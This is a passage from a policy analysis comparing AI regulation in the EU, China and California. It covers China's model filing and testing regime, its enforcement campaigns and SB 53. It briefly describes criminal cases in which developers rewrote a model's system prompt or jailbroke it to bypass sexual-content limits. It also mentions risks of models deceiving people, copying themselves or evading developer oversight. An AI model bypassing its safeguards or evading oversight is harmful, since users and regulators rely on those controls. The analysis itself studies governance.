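The letter's second demand may matter more in the long run. Its signatories point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, including training compute and evaluation results. Outsiders can usually only estimate how many operations a developer used to train a model. If the developer reports a figure just below 10^25, it may escape Article 55, including the duty to report serious incidents. The August questions do not solve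 this problem, because the answers are also the companies' own statements.

Checking a company's declaration is slow work for an office with 38 people in its safety unit. Officials could demand training records under Article 91 and compare them with the electricity and chips the company used. They could also rerun a sample of its evaluations under Article 92, with the model's safeguards on and off. A mismatch would give the Commission a case for a fine under Article 101. The Commission would not need to argue about testing before release, because giving the regulator misleading information is itself a breach.

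## China's filing system and what a filing number proves

In Europe, a company can release a general-purpose model without asking permission, and the AI Office may question it later. In China, officials test a new chatbot before the public can use it and give the company a filing number once they are satisfied. The CAC now publishes a running total of these filings about every two months, but that total may not be a good measure of how much China worries about AI.

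### What the published rules require

China's first binding rules on algorithms took effect in March 2022. They cover the software that selects which news, videos or products a user sees. Article 24 gives providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people ten working days from launch to submit their name, the form of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a summary for publication. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) adds that developers must report which datasets they used for training. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the rules left the contents of the filing vague.

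The deadline falls after launch, so a provider doesn't need approval to start. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, infers that the drafters intended a simple register.

Even a simple register can get companies to explain how their algorithms work. The 2022 rules required platforms to protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, after a magazine described food couriers running red lights to meet their delivery times. Meituan, one of China's two dominant food delivery companies, wrote in the public part of its filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. An engineering manager told the Carnegie Endowment's researcher that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. But state media and public anger were also pressing the platforms to make such changes, so the filing may only have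 given Meituan a place to advertise them.

Rules on synthetic media repeated the filing duty in late 2022, and the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, did the same. Their Article 17 requires providers to file under the 2022 rules and to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", but does not name those provisions. From the text alone, a reader would expect a chatbot to face the same paperwork as a video feed.

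### A stricter procedure that the rules did not describe

In practice, the CAC added a separate procedure for generative AI, creating what Chinese lawyers call a "dual registration system". One lawyer explained that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." The original algorithm filing is done online and is largely a formality, according to Bit Wise, while the generative AI filing involves several rounds of official testing. The CAC never announced the difference. The main public hint was that it listed generative AI services in separate notices, compiled from those of its provincial offices, rather than on the algorithm registry's website.

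Two years later, Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, found that the mix of online forms, consultations and testing still had no explicit legal basis. Lawyers nevertheless now treat the two filings as routine. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for practitioners, describes, for example, a product that combines generative AI with search and ranking algorithms. The company makes a generative AI filing for the first component and algorithm filings for the other two.

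A company whose product only calls a model that already has a filing can use a shorter route, registration with the provincial office.

| Procedure | Who uses it | What officials do | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Services that rank, recommend or generate content | Mostly review paperwork | 5,822 entries (November 2025) |
| Generative AI filing | Public-facing generative AI services | Review documents and test the model | 1,245 services (31 October 2026) |
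| Local registration | Applications that call a filed model | Review at provincial level | 955 applications (31 October 2026) |

Adding these counts together would count many products more than once. Pi and colleagues, who compiled the algorithm filing count, found that nearly nine in ten of those filings concern generative AI, so many of the same products also appear in the other lists.

### From application to filing number

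The generative AI filing usually goes as follows:

1. The company completes the algorithm filing online. It uploads its business licence, identity documents for its legal representative and for the person responsible for the algorithm, and a self-assessment on a CAC template.
2. The company deals with the CAC office in its province. The people Bit Wise interviewed disagreed about whether the company applies or waits for the CAC to call it in. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests or only forward the documents to Beijing.
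3. The company submits five attachments: a security self-assessment report, the service agreement for users, the rules its staff followed when they labelled training data, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions.
4. The company creates test accounts so that officials can question the model. Some lawyers said that the CAC hires outside agencies to do this. There is no official information on what the testers ask, but every insider expected content control to be central.
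5. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again. This can take several rounds.
6. The provincial office announces the filing, and the CAC adds it to the national list. An application that uses the service must then show the model's name and filing number prominently or on its product page.

Filing takes three to six months, compared with two to three months for a local registration, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance guidance website. A company must report changes to its filing within ten working days. It should also repeat the whole security assessment after an "important" update to the model, but the relevant national standard gives little guidance on which updates are important.

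An entry in the algorithm registry shows that a company went through the filing procedure at some point, but the version people use today may be quite different. DeepSeek's first entry, for example, dates from June 2024, and the company released the model that made it famous in January 2025.

### What the tests look for

The national standard on generative AI is the best public guide to what officials want. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, analyses the May 2024 draft, and the final version took effect in 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies treat it as the benchmark for filing. It lists 31 risks in five categories. The first category covers political content, such as text that undermines national unity or social stability, and the second covers discrimination.

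Tech Jacks Solutions gives the most complete figures for the tests. Bit Wise confirms the 31 risks, the 2,000 questions and the 95% refusal rate, but the other figures come from a single, weaker source.

| Test | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General questions across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | At least 95% refused |
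| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords on 17 risks | Weekly updates |
| Samples of training data | Not given | 96% acceptable when people check, 98% when software does |

The keyword library covers only political content and discrimination, which seem to account for 17 of the 31 risks (55%). The questions a model should refuse come from the same two categories. The test of harmless questions catches models that refuse too much, which suggests the government also wants the chatbots to be useful.

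None of the 31 risks appears to be a severe risk in the sense used here. The February 2024 technical document on which the standard is based separately listed long-term dangers that developers should also pay attention to, including models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons. It didn't explain how to test for these dangers, and the draft national standard dropped the passage. A question about explosives might still fall under one of the political headings, which include national security. But a developer could probably pass every required test without asking its model for help with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. China discusses such dangers mainly in non-binding guidance, such as its AI Safety Governance Framework.

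The pass marks also suit political content better than severe risks. If a chatbot gives a poor answer to one sensitive question in ten, censors can catch many of the bad answers with keyword filters and delete others later, but a model that gave one user in ten working instructions for a nerve agent would be a disaster. The standard's tests are simple questions and answers, and testers don't have to try to trick the model. Someone who wants help with a weapon will rephrase a question many times, so tests for severe risks need testers who do the same. Bit Wise notes that a separate standard on machine learning covers some deliberate attacks, and that Chinese chatbots often close a conversation after a refusal, which makes repeated attempts harder.

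Developers can run the standard's tests themselves or hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost nobody hires one. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use training data that breaks the rules and hide it from regulators.

Provincial offices make up for some of this by asking for more than the standard requires, according to NetEase, a Chinese technology company. It advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase sells compliance services, so it has a reason to make the process sound demanding, but the advice fits what the lawyers said about repeated rounds of testing.

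The officials' own tests might include unpublished questions about weapons or cyberattacks. The Carnegie Endowment gives one reason to doubt that they cover these subjects extensively: the CAC has long experience controlling online content but limited in-house technical expertise in AI, and relies on outside specialists.

### Registration or licence?

Two prominent scholars of Chinese AI policy have described the filing system in almost opposite ways. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, wrote that lawyers had seen many AI firms "merely required to register" their assessments with local CAC offices, without needing a licence. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that regulators treated the process "more like a licensing regime", because they withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Bit Wise quotes both and points out that China regulates generative AI lightly if officials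 only keep a register, but if they can block a release, they have a tool to control speech now and could later use it against severe risks.

Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* bases its wider argument on how the measures changed between the April 2023 draft and the final version in July. The draft required providers to ensure that AI-generated content was true and accurate, while the final version only asks them to take appropriate steps to do so. The final version also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model to stop it generating illegal content, and it exempts companies, universities and research institutes that do not offer their systems to the public. Zhang reads these changes as a message to investors and officials that the state wants the industry to grow. She also doubts that the government is strongly committed to strict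 rules, since it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products.

However, the same paper calls the pre-launch assessment a "licensing requirement" and describes China as the only country to have one. Zhang mainly argues that the rules put a light burden on the industry as a whole, which can be true even if a company needs permission to launch a chatbot.

The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 mostly support Sheehan's reading for public-facing models. One said that a company can't really "fail" because it can adjust the model and try again, though some companies may be stuck in this cycle for a long time. For the company, a long delay is hard to distinguish from a refused licence, since the service stays offline in the meantime.

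Bit Wise also cites an estimate from the Chinese news outlet 36kr that China had 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45% had completed the filing. Research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to release them. Without those, the share that had completed it rises to about 56%, if all the filed models came from companies. The remaining 44% could have been waiting for approval, but some may never have applied.

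The lawyers' accounts contradicted one another on several points, though they agreed that the procedure kept changing. One lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings at the time and was considering full tests only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs.

Pi and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Sheehan's by comparing China's system with Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a public register of algorithms that government bodies use. British departments write their own entries, nobody approves them, and a department can use a tool that has no entry. In 2022 two police forces published an entry for a tool that estimates the risk of further domestic abuse, and promised to add an impact assessment before using it. The entry still had no assessment in 2025,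 although the forces had put the tool on hold. In China, launching a public-facing service without a filing number is illegal, and some app stores require the number before they list an app.

The study therefore classes the Chinese system as "pre-market approval". But it relies mainly on published documents and registry entries, and it acknowledges that it could not establish how officials check companies' submissions or whether they have enough capacity to do so. The comparison is good evidence that companies need permission, but it cannot show how carefully anyone examines a model before granting it.

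Apple began submitting parts of its AI system, Apple Intelligence, to the Chinese authorities in early 2025, according to Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. China paused the review in June 2025. Reuters' *Apple Intelligence AI service cleared for use on iPhones in China* (2026) reported the CAC's approval in July 2026, with Alibaba's and Baidu's models set to supply some of the capabilities. Apple had strong reasons to launch quickly, so it would not have waited over a year if it had only needed to submit a form within ten working days of launch.

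Sheehan's reading fits later practice better than Zhang's for public-facing generative AI, but Zhang's description of light registration still fits the algorithm filing and the local registration of applications.

Officials may have delayed Apple's approval for political reasons. The review took place during a technology dispute with the United States, and most foreign AI models are officially unavailable in China. A government can delay a licence for such reasons whether or not it is concerned about severe risks, so Apple's long wait does not show that the CAC was worried about safety.

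### The totals and the monthly rate

The earliest total here, 190 filed services in August 2024, comes from Bit Wise. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 by the end of 2025, with 446 added that year, so there were 302 at the end of 2024. The mid-2025 figure is from MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Digital Policy Alert recorded 48 new filings for January and February 2026 and 72 for March and April. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reports 1,112 by the end of August, including 124 added in July and August, so there were 988 at the end of June. The latest total comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

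| Date | Filed services | New filings per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | About 25 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 23 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 52 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 24 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 36 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 60 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 62 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 67 |

Filings rose from an average of 37 a month in 2025 to 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) warns that the totals don't equal the number of models China has developed or the number of companies in the industry. One company can file several services.

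The monthly rate measures how many services get through the procedure, not how hard it is to get through. It fell by more than half at the start of 2026 and had almost tripled by the autumn. The Chinese New Year holiday is a simpler explanation for the drop than a sudden tightening by the CAC, and growing demand for AI services, rather than a relaxation by the summer, may explain much of the rise.

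The CAC publishes only successful filings, not the number of companies that applied, so an observer can't tell from the list how strict the review is. A regulator that receives 70 applications a month and approves nearly all of them would publish about the same number of filings as one that receives 200 and sends two-thirds back for more work. The list also doesn't distinguish a service that passed on its first attempt from one that took five.

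The time each filing takes would be more informative. When the queue's length is steady, the number of services under review equals the number approved per month multiplied by the average wait in months. At 67 approvals a month and a wait of three to six months, about 200 to 400 services would be under review at any time. This is a rough estimate, since the number of filings has been growing.

Filing numbers may help measure how long reviews take. ITHome's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026) reports that Apple Intelligence was filed on 8 July 2026 under the number Shanghai-AppleZhiNeng-202506160057. The digits seem to begin with a date, 16 June 2025. If that is when the authorities accepted the application, the review took almost thirteen months. After checking with a few companies what the date means, an observer could repeat the calculation for a sample of services to see whether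 the typical wait was getting longer or shorter.

The CAC was already struggling with its workload in 2024, when it completed about 25 filings a month. It now completes more than twice as many. It may have hired more staff, outsourced more testing or made the tests shorter. Only the first two would suggest that the government was spending more on oversight.

### Local governments that want more filings

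Some local governments have reasons to want more filings. Shenzhen has offered companies up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm they register, according to Pi and colleagues. That could easily be enough to make a small company file a product it would not otherwise have launched. The subsidy probably inflates the algorithm registry more than the list of generative AI services, because algorithm filings are easier to complete. Most organisations in that registry (76%) have only one entry.

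Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) publicizes the city's more than 200 registered models, about 30% of the national total. Cities do not usually publicize how many of their companies have had to undergo safety inspections, so local officials seem to see a filing mainly as a sign that an AI company has a product ready to sell. The CAC's provincial offices may be under some pressure to help local companies pass, although the subsidy is not evidence that any office has lowered its requirements.

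### How much weight a filing deserves

Of the three tests for acts of enforcement, the generative AI filing does well on who bears the burden, because most of the companies that wait for months and retrain their models are Chinese. It fails the test of severe risk, because the standard concentrates on political content. Discretion is harder to judge. Officials have to process the applications they receive, but they seem free to decide how much to demand.

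Suppose that among governments as concerned about online speech as China's, 90% of those committed to AI safety would run such a filing system, and 85% of the uncommitted ones would too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, which raises a neutral observer's estimate of the probability that the government is committed from 50% to about 51%. Each further filing adds almost no evidence, because the same officials apply the same procedure for the same reasons.

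Dropping the passage on long-term dangers from the standard is slight evidence against commitment. If, for illustration, 40% of committed governments and 50% of uncommitted ones would have dropped it, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 and the estimate falls to about 46%. The ratio should not be much lower, because the passage contained no tests and removing it changed little for developers.

The filing system may matter more as a tool that officials could later use against other hazards. Sheehan calls tools like the algorithm registry "regulatory scaffolding" because regulators can reuse them for each new set of rules. The CAC has already extended the generative AI filing to AI that runs on phones, and in September and October 2026 it accepted a service designed to imitate human interaction. Officials could add questions about pathogens or cyberattacks without creating a new procedure, though they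 would need new expertise.

The generative AI filing system would still miss models that a company keeps for internal use, because Article 17 covers only services that can influence the public. A Chinese developer could therefore have an accident like OpenAI's with a powerful model that no official had seen.

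## What Chinese regulators punish, and which risks they leave to guidance

Chinese regulators act against companies that break the rules after getting a filing number and against companies that try to launch without one. Because officials can choose which offenders to pursue, these actions are better evidence of what worries them than the filings are.

Between April 2024 and early December 2026, the CAC and its provincial offices had platforms delete millions of AI-generated posts and acted against thousands of AI products, and courts jailed eight people in two cases over AI-generated pornography. None of the actions described below punished anyone for a model's ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control.

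### How a campaign works

Most of the public enforcement record comes from campaigns. The CAC announces a list of problems and an end date, provincial offices and platforms look for offenders, and the CAC then publishes totals and a few sample cases. It also runs campaigns on many issues besides AI. One in late 2025 dealt with live-streamers who pressed viewers to send them paid gifts, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird.

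The main AI campaign began on 30 April 2026 and was due to last four months, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists its 14 targets. The first phase concerned AI services, and its seven targets were missing filings, weak safety filters, unsafe training data, tampering with training data ("data poisoning"), missing labels, illegal uses of AI, and poorly managed open-source models. The second phase concerned content, including false information, impersonation, harm to minors, and "digital swill" (mass-produced, low-quality AI material).

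Provincial offices chose their own methods. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that Beijing's office combined platforms' own checks with patrols and tip-offs, while Guangdong's inspected companies on site and summoned some for warnings.

The table also includes an earlier national campaign, with totals from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), and a drive against unlabelled AI content that TechNode (2026) reported.

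| Announced | Campaign | Posts removed | Accounts penalised | Products, websites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI misuse, first phase | 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 | Over 3,500 |
| February 2026 | Unlabelled AI content | 543,000 | 13,421 | Not given |
| 6 July 2026 | AI misuse, first phase | Over 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| 2 September 2026 | AI misuse, second phase | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 |

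The 5.61 million in the last row covers only the campaign's second phase, according to Xinhua's Chinese report, *查处账号4.9万余个 中央网信办深入整治AI应用乱象* (2026). Xinhua's English report, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), presents the figure as the result of the campaign. The two phases together removed more than 11.6 million posts.

From the first phase of 2025 to the first phase of 2026, the number of deleted posts rose about sixfold and the number of products about fourfold. The CAC may have tried harder, or there may have been much more AI content to delete. It's impossible to tell which from the totals, because the CAC doesn't publish how many posts its staff or the platforms checked. The totals also depend on which categories the CAC chose to count. From the first to the second phase of 2026, the number of products fell by more than 80% while the number of accounts nearly doubled, probably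 because the targets had changed from services to content.

The figures also depend on where the platforms are based. In June 2025, TechNode (2025) reported that Shanghai's office alone had removed 820,000 posts and 2,700 AI agents. If the national totals include these, Shanghai accounted for about 85% of the posts and over three-quarters of the products. Its office oversees Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, which have users all over China, so a ranking of provinces by deletions would mostly show which provinces have large platforms.

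A number in the last column does not necessarily mean that a product disappeared. VietTimes' *Trung Quốc mạnh tay dọn rác mạng* reports that authorities used warnings, administrative penalties and app removals against operators who refused to fix their products. Other operators may only have had to change a filter or delete a character. The totals do show that the CAC can get nearly every large Chinese platform to work on a problem of its choosing within weeks.

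### Unfiled services and missing labels

Beyond the large totals, the record has more detail about how regulators treat individual companies. In November 2025, Shanghai's office reported the results of a local drive, which Bird & Bird summarises. The office had app stores remove 54 apps that used generative AI in breach of the rules, and it reinspected 26 websites that it had earlier told to remove some functions. It penalised three websites that refused to make changes. It did not penalise five others that had skipped the required security assessment or offered to ghostwrite academic papers, because it was their first offence, and officials explained to them how to file.

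The three penalties were the office's first under the Interim Measures on generative AI, which had by then been in force for 27 months. Bird & Bird does not give the amounts. Officials began with advice and punished only those who refused it, which fits the escalation ladder well. A foreign observer looking for fines in Shanghai before late 2025 would therefore have found none under the country's main AI rules.

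App stores carry out much of the daily enforcement. Huawei added a special check of filings and labels to its store in 2026, and Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo also rechecked apps already in their stores. The CAC can therefore keep an unfiled app off most Chinese phones without going to court.

The labelling rules, in effect since September 2025, require AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded marks. On 25 November 2025 the CAC announced that it had summoned the operators of a group of apps that broke these rules, set them deadlines and taken apps offline. In April 2026, regulators opened inquiries into three platforms, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). These are among the lighter penalties available,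 though punishing individual employees may deter managers more than a modest company fine.

### Two criminal cases

The heaviest penalties came from the criminal courts. Alien Chat, launched in June 2023, was a companion app for talking with invented characters. Its makers connected it to an overseas language model and rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, so that the model would ignore its limits on sexual content. The app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of 3.63 million yuan, or about €445,000 according to El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026). Police investigated after users complained, and arrested the developer and the operator in April 2024. They sampled 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats involved 141 of the 150 users.

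In September 2025 a Shanghai district court sentenced one of the two men to four years and the other to eighteen months. On 3 December 2026 the appeal court upheld both sentences but changed the offence from producing obscene materials for profit to producing and disseminating them, as Yangtse Evening Post's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) reports.

The law fit the case poorly, and the charge against one defendant changed twice. ITHome's *国内首起 AI 开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* reports that police detained him for producing obscene materials, prosecutors indicted him for disseminating them, and the trial court convicted him of producing them. His lawyers argued that he had only wanted livelier characters and that private chats harm nobody outside the conversation. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月* (2026) reports the trial court's answer that the developers could predict and control what the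 model wrote. The court agreed that private chats were not typical dissemination, yet the final verdict includes the dissemination offence.

According to Sud.ua's *В Китае впервые рассматривается уголовное дело в отношении ИИ-сервиса за непристойный контент*, the app had also run without the required security assessment or registration. But the two men went to prison for obscenity, so their sentences are weak evidence of what would happen to a company whose only fault was a missing filing.

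A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, applied the same reasoning to a smaller business. Six people had adapted a model to sell sexual chats and images through an overseas platform. Global Times' *Six jailed in China for using AI 'jailbreak' restrictions* reports that they took in about 170,000 yuan. They received fines and prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. The court held that bypassing a model's safety restrictions to generate obscene content counts as producing that content, even when users type the requests.

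Both judgments treat removing safeguards as a deliberate act for which the developer is personally responsible. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against someone who removed a model's safeguards to sell attack software, if an existing offence covered the output. The reasoning would be harder to use against a careful company whose model turned out to be dangerous, because both courts relied on the defendants' control over what the model produced.

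### Sorting the record by risk

Official announcements group cases by type of misconduct, so the table below regroups them by harm. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) covers the clearest political case, in which the CAC found that false posts had damaged the army's image. The privacy entry comes from the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025).

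| Type of risk | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | Penalties for accounts that spread AI-made false information about the military | June 2026 |
| Pornography | Prison for the makers of Alien Chat and the Yuyao service | Arrests in 2024 and 2025 |
| Fraud and impersonation | Action against over 11,000 accounts that impersonated public figures | November 2025 |
| Harm to minors | Penalties for accounts that published violent AI cartoons aimed at children | September 2026 |
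| Privacy | Official notice that 35 apps had collected personal data illegally | May 2025 |
| Severe risk | None among the actions described here | |

Regulators announce few political cases compared with those about pornography or impersonation, but this probably understates how much the state cares about politics. The filing tests remove most political answers before release, and publicising a forbidden answer also spreads it. Some enforcement targets also combine political and non-political content. etnet's *【ＡＩ】北京市啟動專項行動，整治AI換臉、AI生成謠言等濫用AI技術亂象* describes a one-month campaign in Beijing that targeted, among other things, rumours about politics, disasters and people's livelihoods, so a single deletion total covered both invented floods and unwelcome political claims.

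The item closest to severe risk is the CAC's praise, in its July 2026 summary, for the developer MiniMax, which detected and blocked people who tried to write viruses and phishing software with its AI. The CAC also mentioned that Zhipu, another developer, had built a system to review conversations in which the user's intention changes partway through, a tactic the filing tests do not require testers to try. These safeguards are useful, but the praise is weak evidence of concern about AI catastrophe, because a government that had never considered catastrophe would also want to stop phishing.

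Sanctions over weapons or loss of control may still exist, since the police or security services could have handled a case in secret, or a provincial office could have mentioned one in a notice that attracted no attention. The campaign's list of targets is firmer evidence than the absence of known cases, because the CAC wrote and published it. Four of its 14 headings (weak safety filters, unsafe training data, data poisoning and poorly managed open-source models) are broad enough to cover severe risks, but none mentions them.

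Suppose 60% of governments committed to AI safety would publish such a list, and 80% of uncommitted ones would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, so an observer who thought it 50% likely that the government was committed should now think it about 43% likely. These figures are illustrative, but the ratio should not be much lower, because the CAC has always mainly regulated online content and the government may expect other ministries to deal with weapons.

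### Severe risks in Chinese guidance

Chinese officials have written about these dangers in some detail. In September 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the first AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's direction. The framework covered AI that helps people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons and, as an extreme scenario, AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

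Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025 and is closer to a manual. It contains more than 30 measures for developers, operators and users, arranged by stage of a system's life. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and operators should check outside tools for weaknesses before connecting them. It also recommends kill switches, tests with deliberate attacks, and databases of known risks shared among companies.

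None of this creates a binding duty or sanction. In its announcement, the CAC calls version 2.0 a technical document, and Geopolitechs describes the first version as a "toolbox" rather than hard law. A regulator that wanted to punish a company for not building a kill switch would need to find a breach of some other rule.

Guidance can become binding in practice, however, as the filing standard did once officials began testing models against it. Officials could do the same with the Framework's passages on weapons, although the filing standard's drafters dropped a similar passage.

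Two binding changes took effect in 2026. One is the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January, which mentions AI for the first time. Its AI article commits the state to better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but sets no specific duties for developers.

The rules on human-like AI services, which cover products that imitate a person's character and way of talking, are much more concrete. Five government bodies, including the CAC and the police ministry, issued them jointly, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's digest that its editors partly produced with AI, lists the main prohibitions. Providers may not deliberately blur the line between human and machine, or design a product to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. They also cannot reduce their responsibility by blaming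 the machine's "autonomous behaviour". The last rule would be useful in a loss-of-control accident, but it covers only this one kind of service.

Large companies took the rules seriously. *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* reports that two of China's biggest developers withdrew such products in July. Rules on emotional dependence on chatbots became binding law 200 days after the CAC published its first draft on 27 December 2025. The Framework has covered knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons since September 2024, but more than two years later it was still guidance.

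### Two readings of the same machinery

On one reading, this record should reassure a foreign government. China already uses powers that most countries have only on paper. Officials can get an app removed from the main stores without a court order, and they know which companies run the filed models because each had to submit to tests. They wrote the rules on human-like AI, a new hazard, in under seven months, and the largest companies obey them. TC260 has also drawn up the list of severe risks, so if an accident, for example, alarmed Chinese leaders, regulators would already have working procedures and a rough plan.

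This reading is strongest for models that companies offer as a service inside China. The police stopped Alien Chat as soon as they began to investigate, and a dangerous chatbot would go offline at least as fast.

On the other reading, the enforcement record shows that the state wants control over information and public morals. The CAC has had these powers for years and has used them against rumours, pornography and fake celebrities. In both criminal cases, people had bypassed a model's safety limits, but the courts punished them for the sexual content it produced. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (2026) argues that political requirements increasingly shape how companies design and run AI systems in China. The 200 days suggest that officials make time to address harms they consider urgent.

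The second reading also raises doubts about how well the enforcement machinery would transfer. Regulators can identify obscene chats by reading them, but they would need a biologist to judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would work, and the CAC has limited technical expertise of its own. A dangerous model may also have no public service to shut down. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-source model in July 2026, and according to Merits & Tree it had more parameters than any other open-source model in the world. Removing an app from Huawei's store would not affect people abroad who had already copied such a model. The campaign's targets included poorly managed open-source models, but the published totals mention nine open-source datasets and no open-source models.

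The two readings partly address different questions, the first about what the state could do and the second about what it wants. Commitment to AI safety is a matter of willingness, so even accepting all of the first reading should not raise an observer's estimate of China's commitment much. It should instead affect how quickly the observer expects China to act if its leaders' views change.

The best evidence for telling a government committed to AI safety from an uncommitted one would be an order that makes a Chinese developer delay or change a model because of what it can do with pathogens, cyberattack tools or its own controls. An order about an open-source release would be especially strong evidence, because Chinese companies and officials both gain prestige from those releases and the damage to public order at home might be slight. Suppose that in a given year 15% of committed governments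 would publicly issue such an order and 2% of uncommitted ones would. An order would then be 7.5 times as likely from a committed government, and seeing one would raise a neutral observer's estimate that the government is committed from 50% to about 88%. A year without one would lower the estimate from 50% to only about 46%.

Such an order might never become public, because officials can hold up a filing without explaining why. Observers can interview the lawyers and engineers who take models through the filing tests, as Bit Wise did in 2024, and ask whether the tests now include questions about weapons or cyberattacks and whether any model has failed on them. A few consistent answers would be better evidence than another campaign total, however large.

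The planned AI law may provide an earlier test. According to Merits & Tree, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up work on it. If the draft requires developers to test for the dangers that the Framework describes and penalizes those who do not, it will contradict the claim that the state cares only about information. If it covers labels, minors and content but leaves weapons and loss of control to TC260, that claim will look considerably stronger, because legislators will have left those risks out despite having the Framework's list.

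## US states: frontier AI statutes and the first cases

China still addresses weapons and loss of control through guidance, while California covers both in a binding law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. But when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over attacks by the company's AI agents, he listed claims under much older laws on business practices and public nuisance.

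### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Its central term is "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. These risks are close to the severe risks that foreign governments worry about, and the definition is narrower than the EU's "systemic risk".

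SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, which results would make it act, how it protects a model's weights from theft, and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight. SB 53 leaves less room than the EU's AI Act for lawyers to argue about whether the law reaches tests before release. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

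A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before releasing it. Normally every three months, large developers also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Developers have 15 days to tell the office about a "critical safety incident". If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

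The law also protects employees whose job is to deal with these risks. A company may not punish them for reporting a serious danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report it internally. Employees can sue the company themselves if it retaliates.

For the other duties, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined $600 million under the AI Act's 3% rule, while one maximum penalty under California's SB 53 would be 0.005% of its turnover. SB 53 also doesn't give the attorney general the AI Office's power to order a model off the market.

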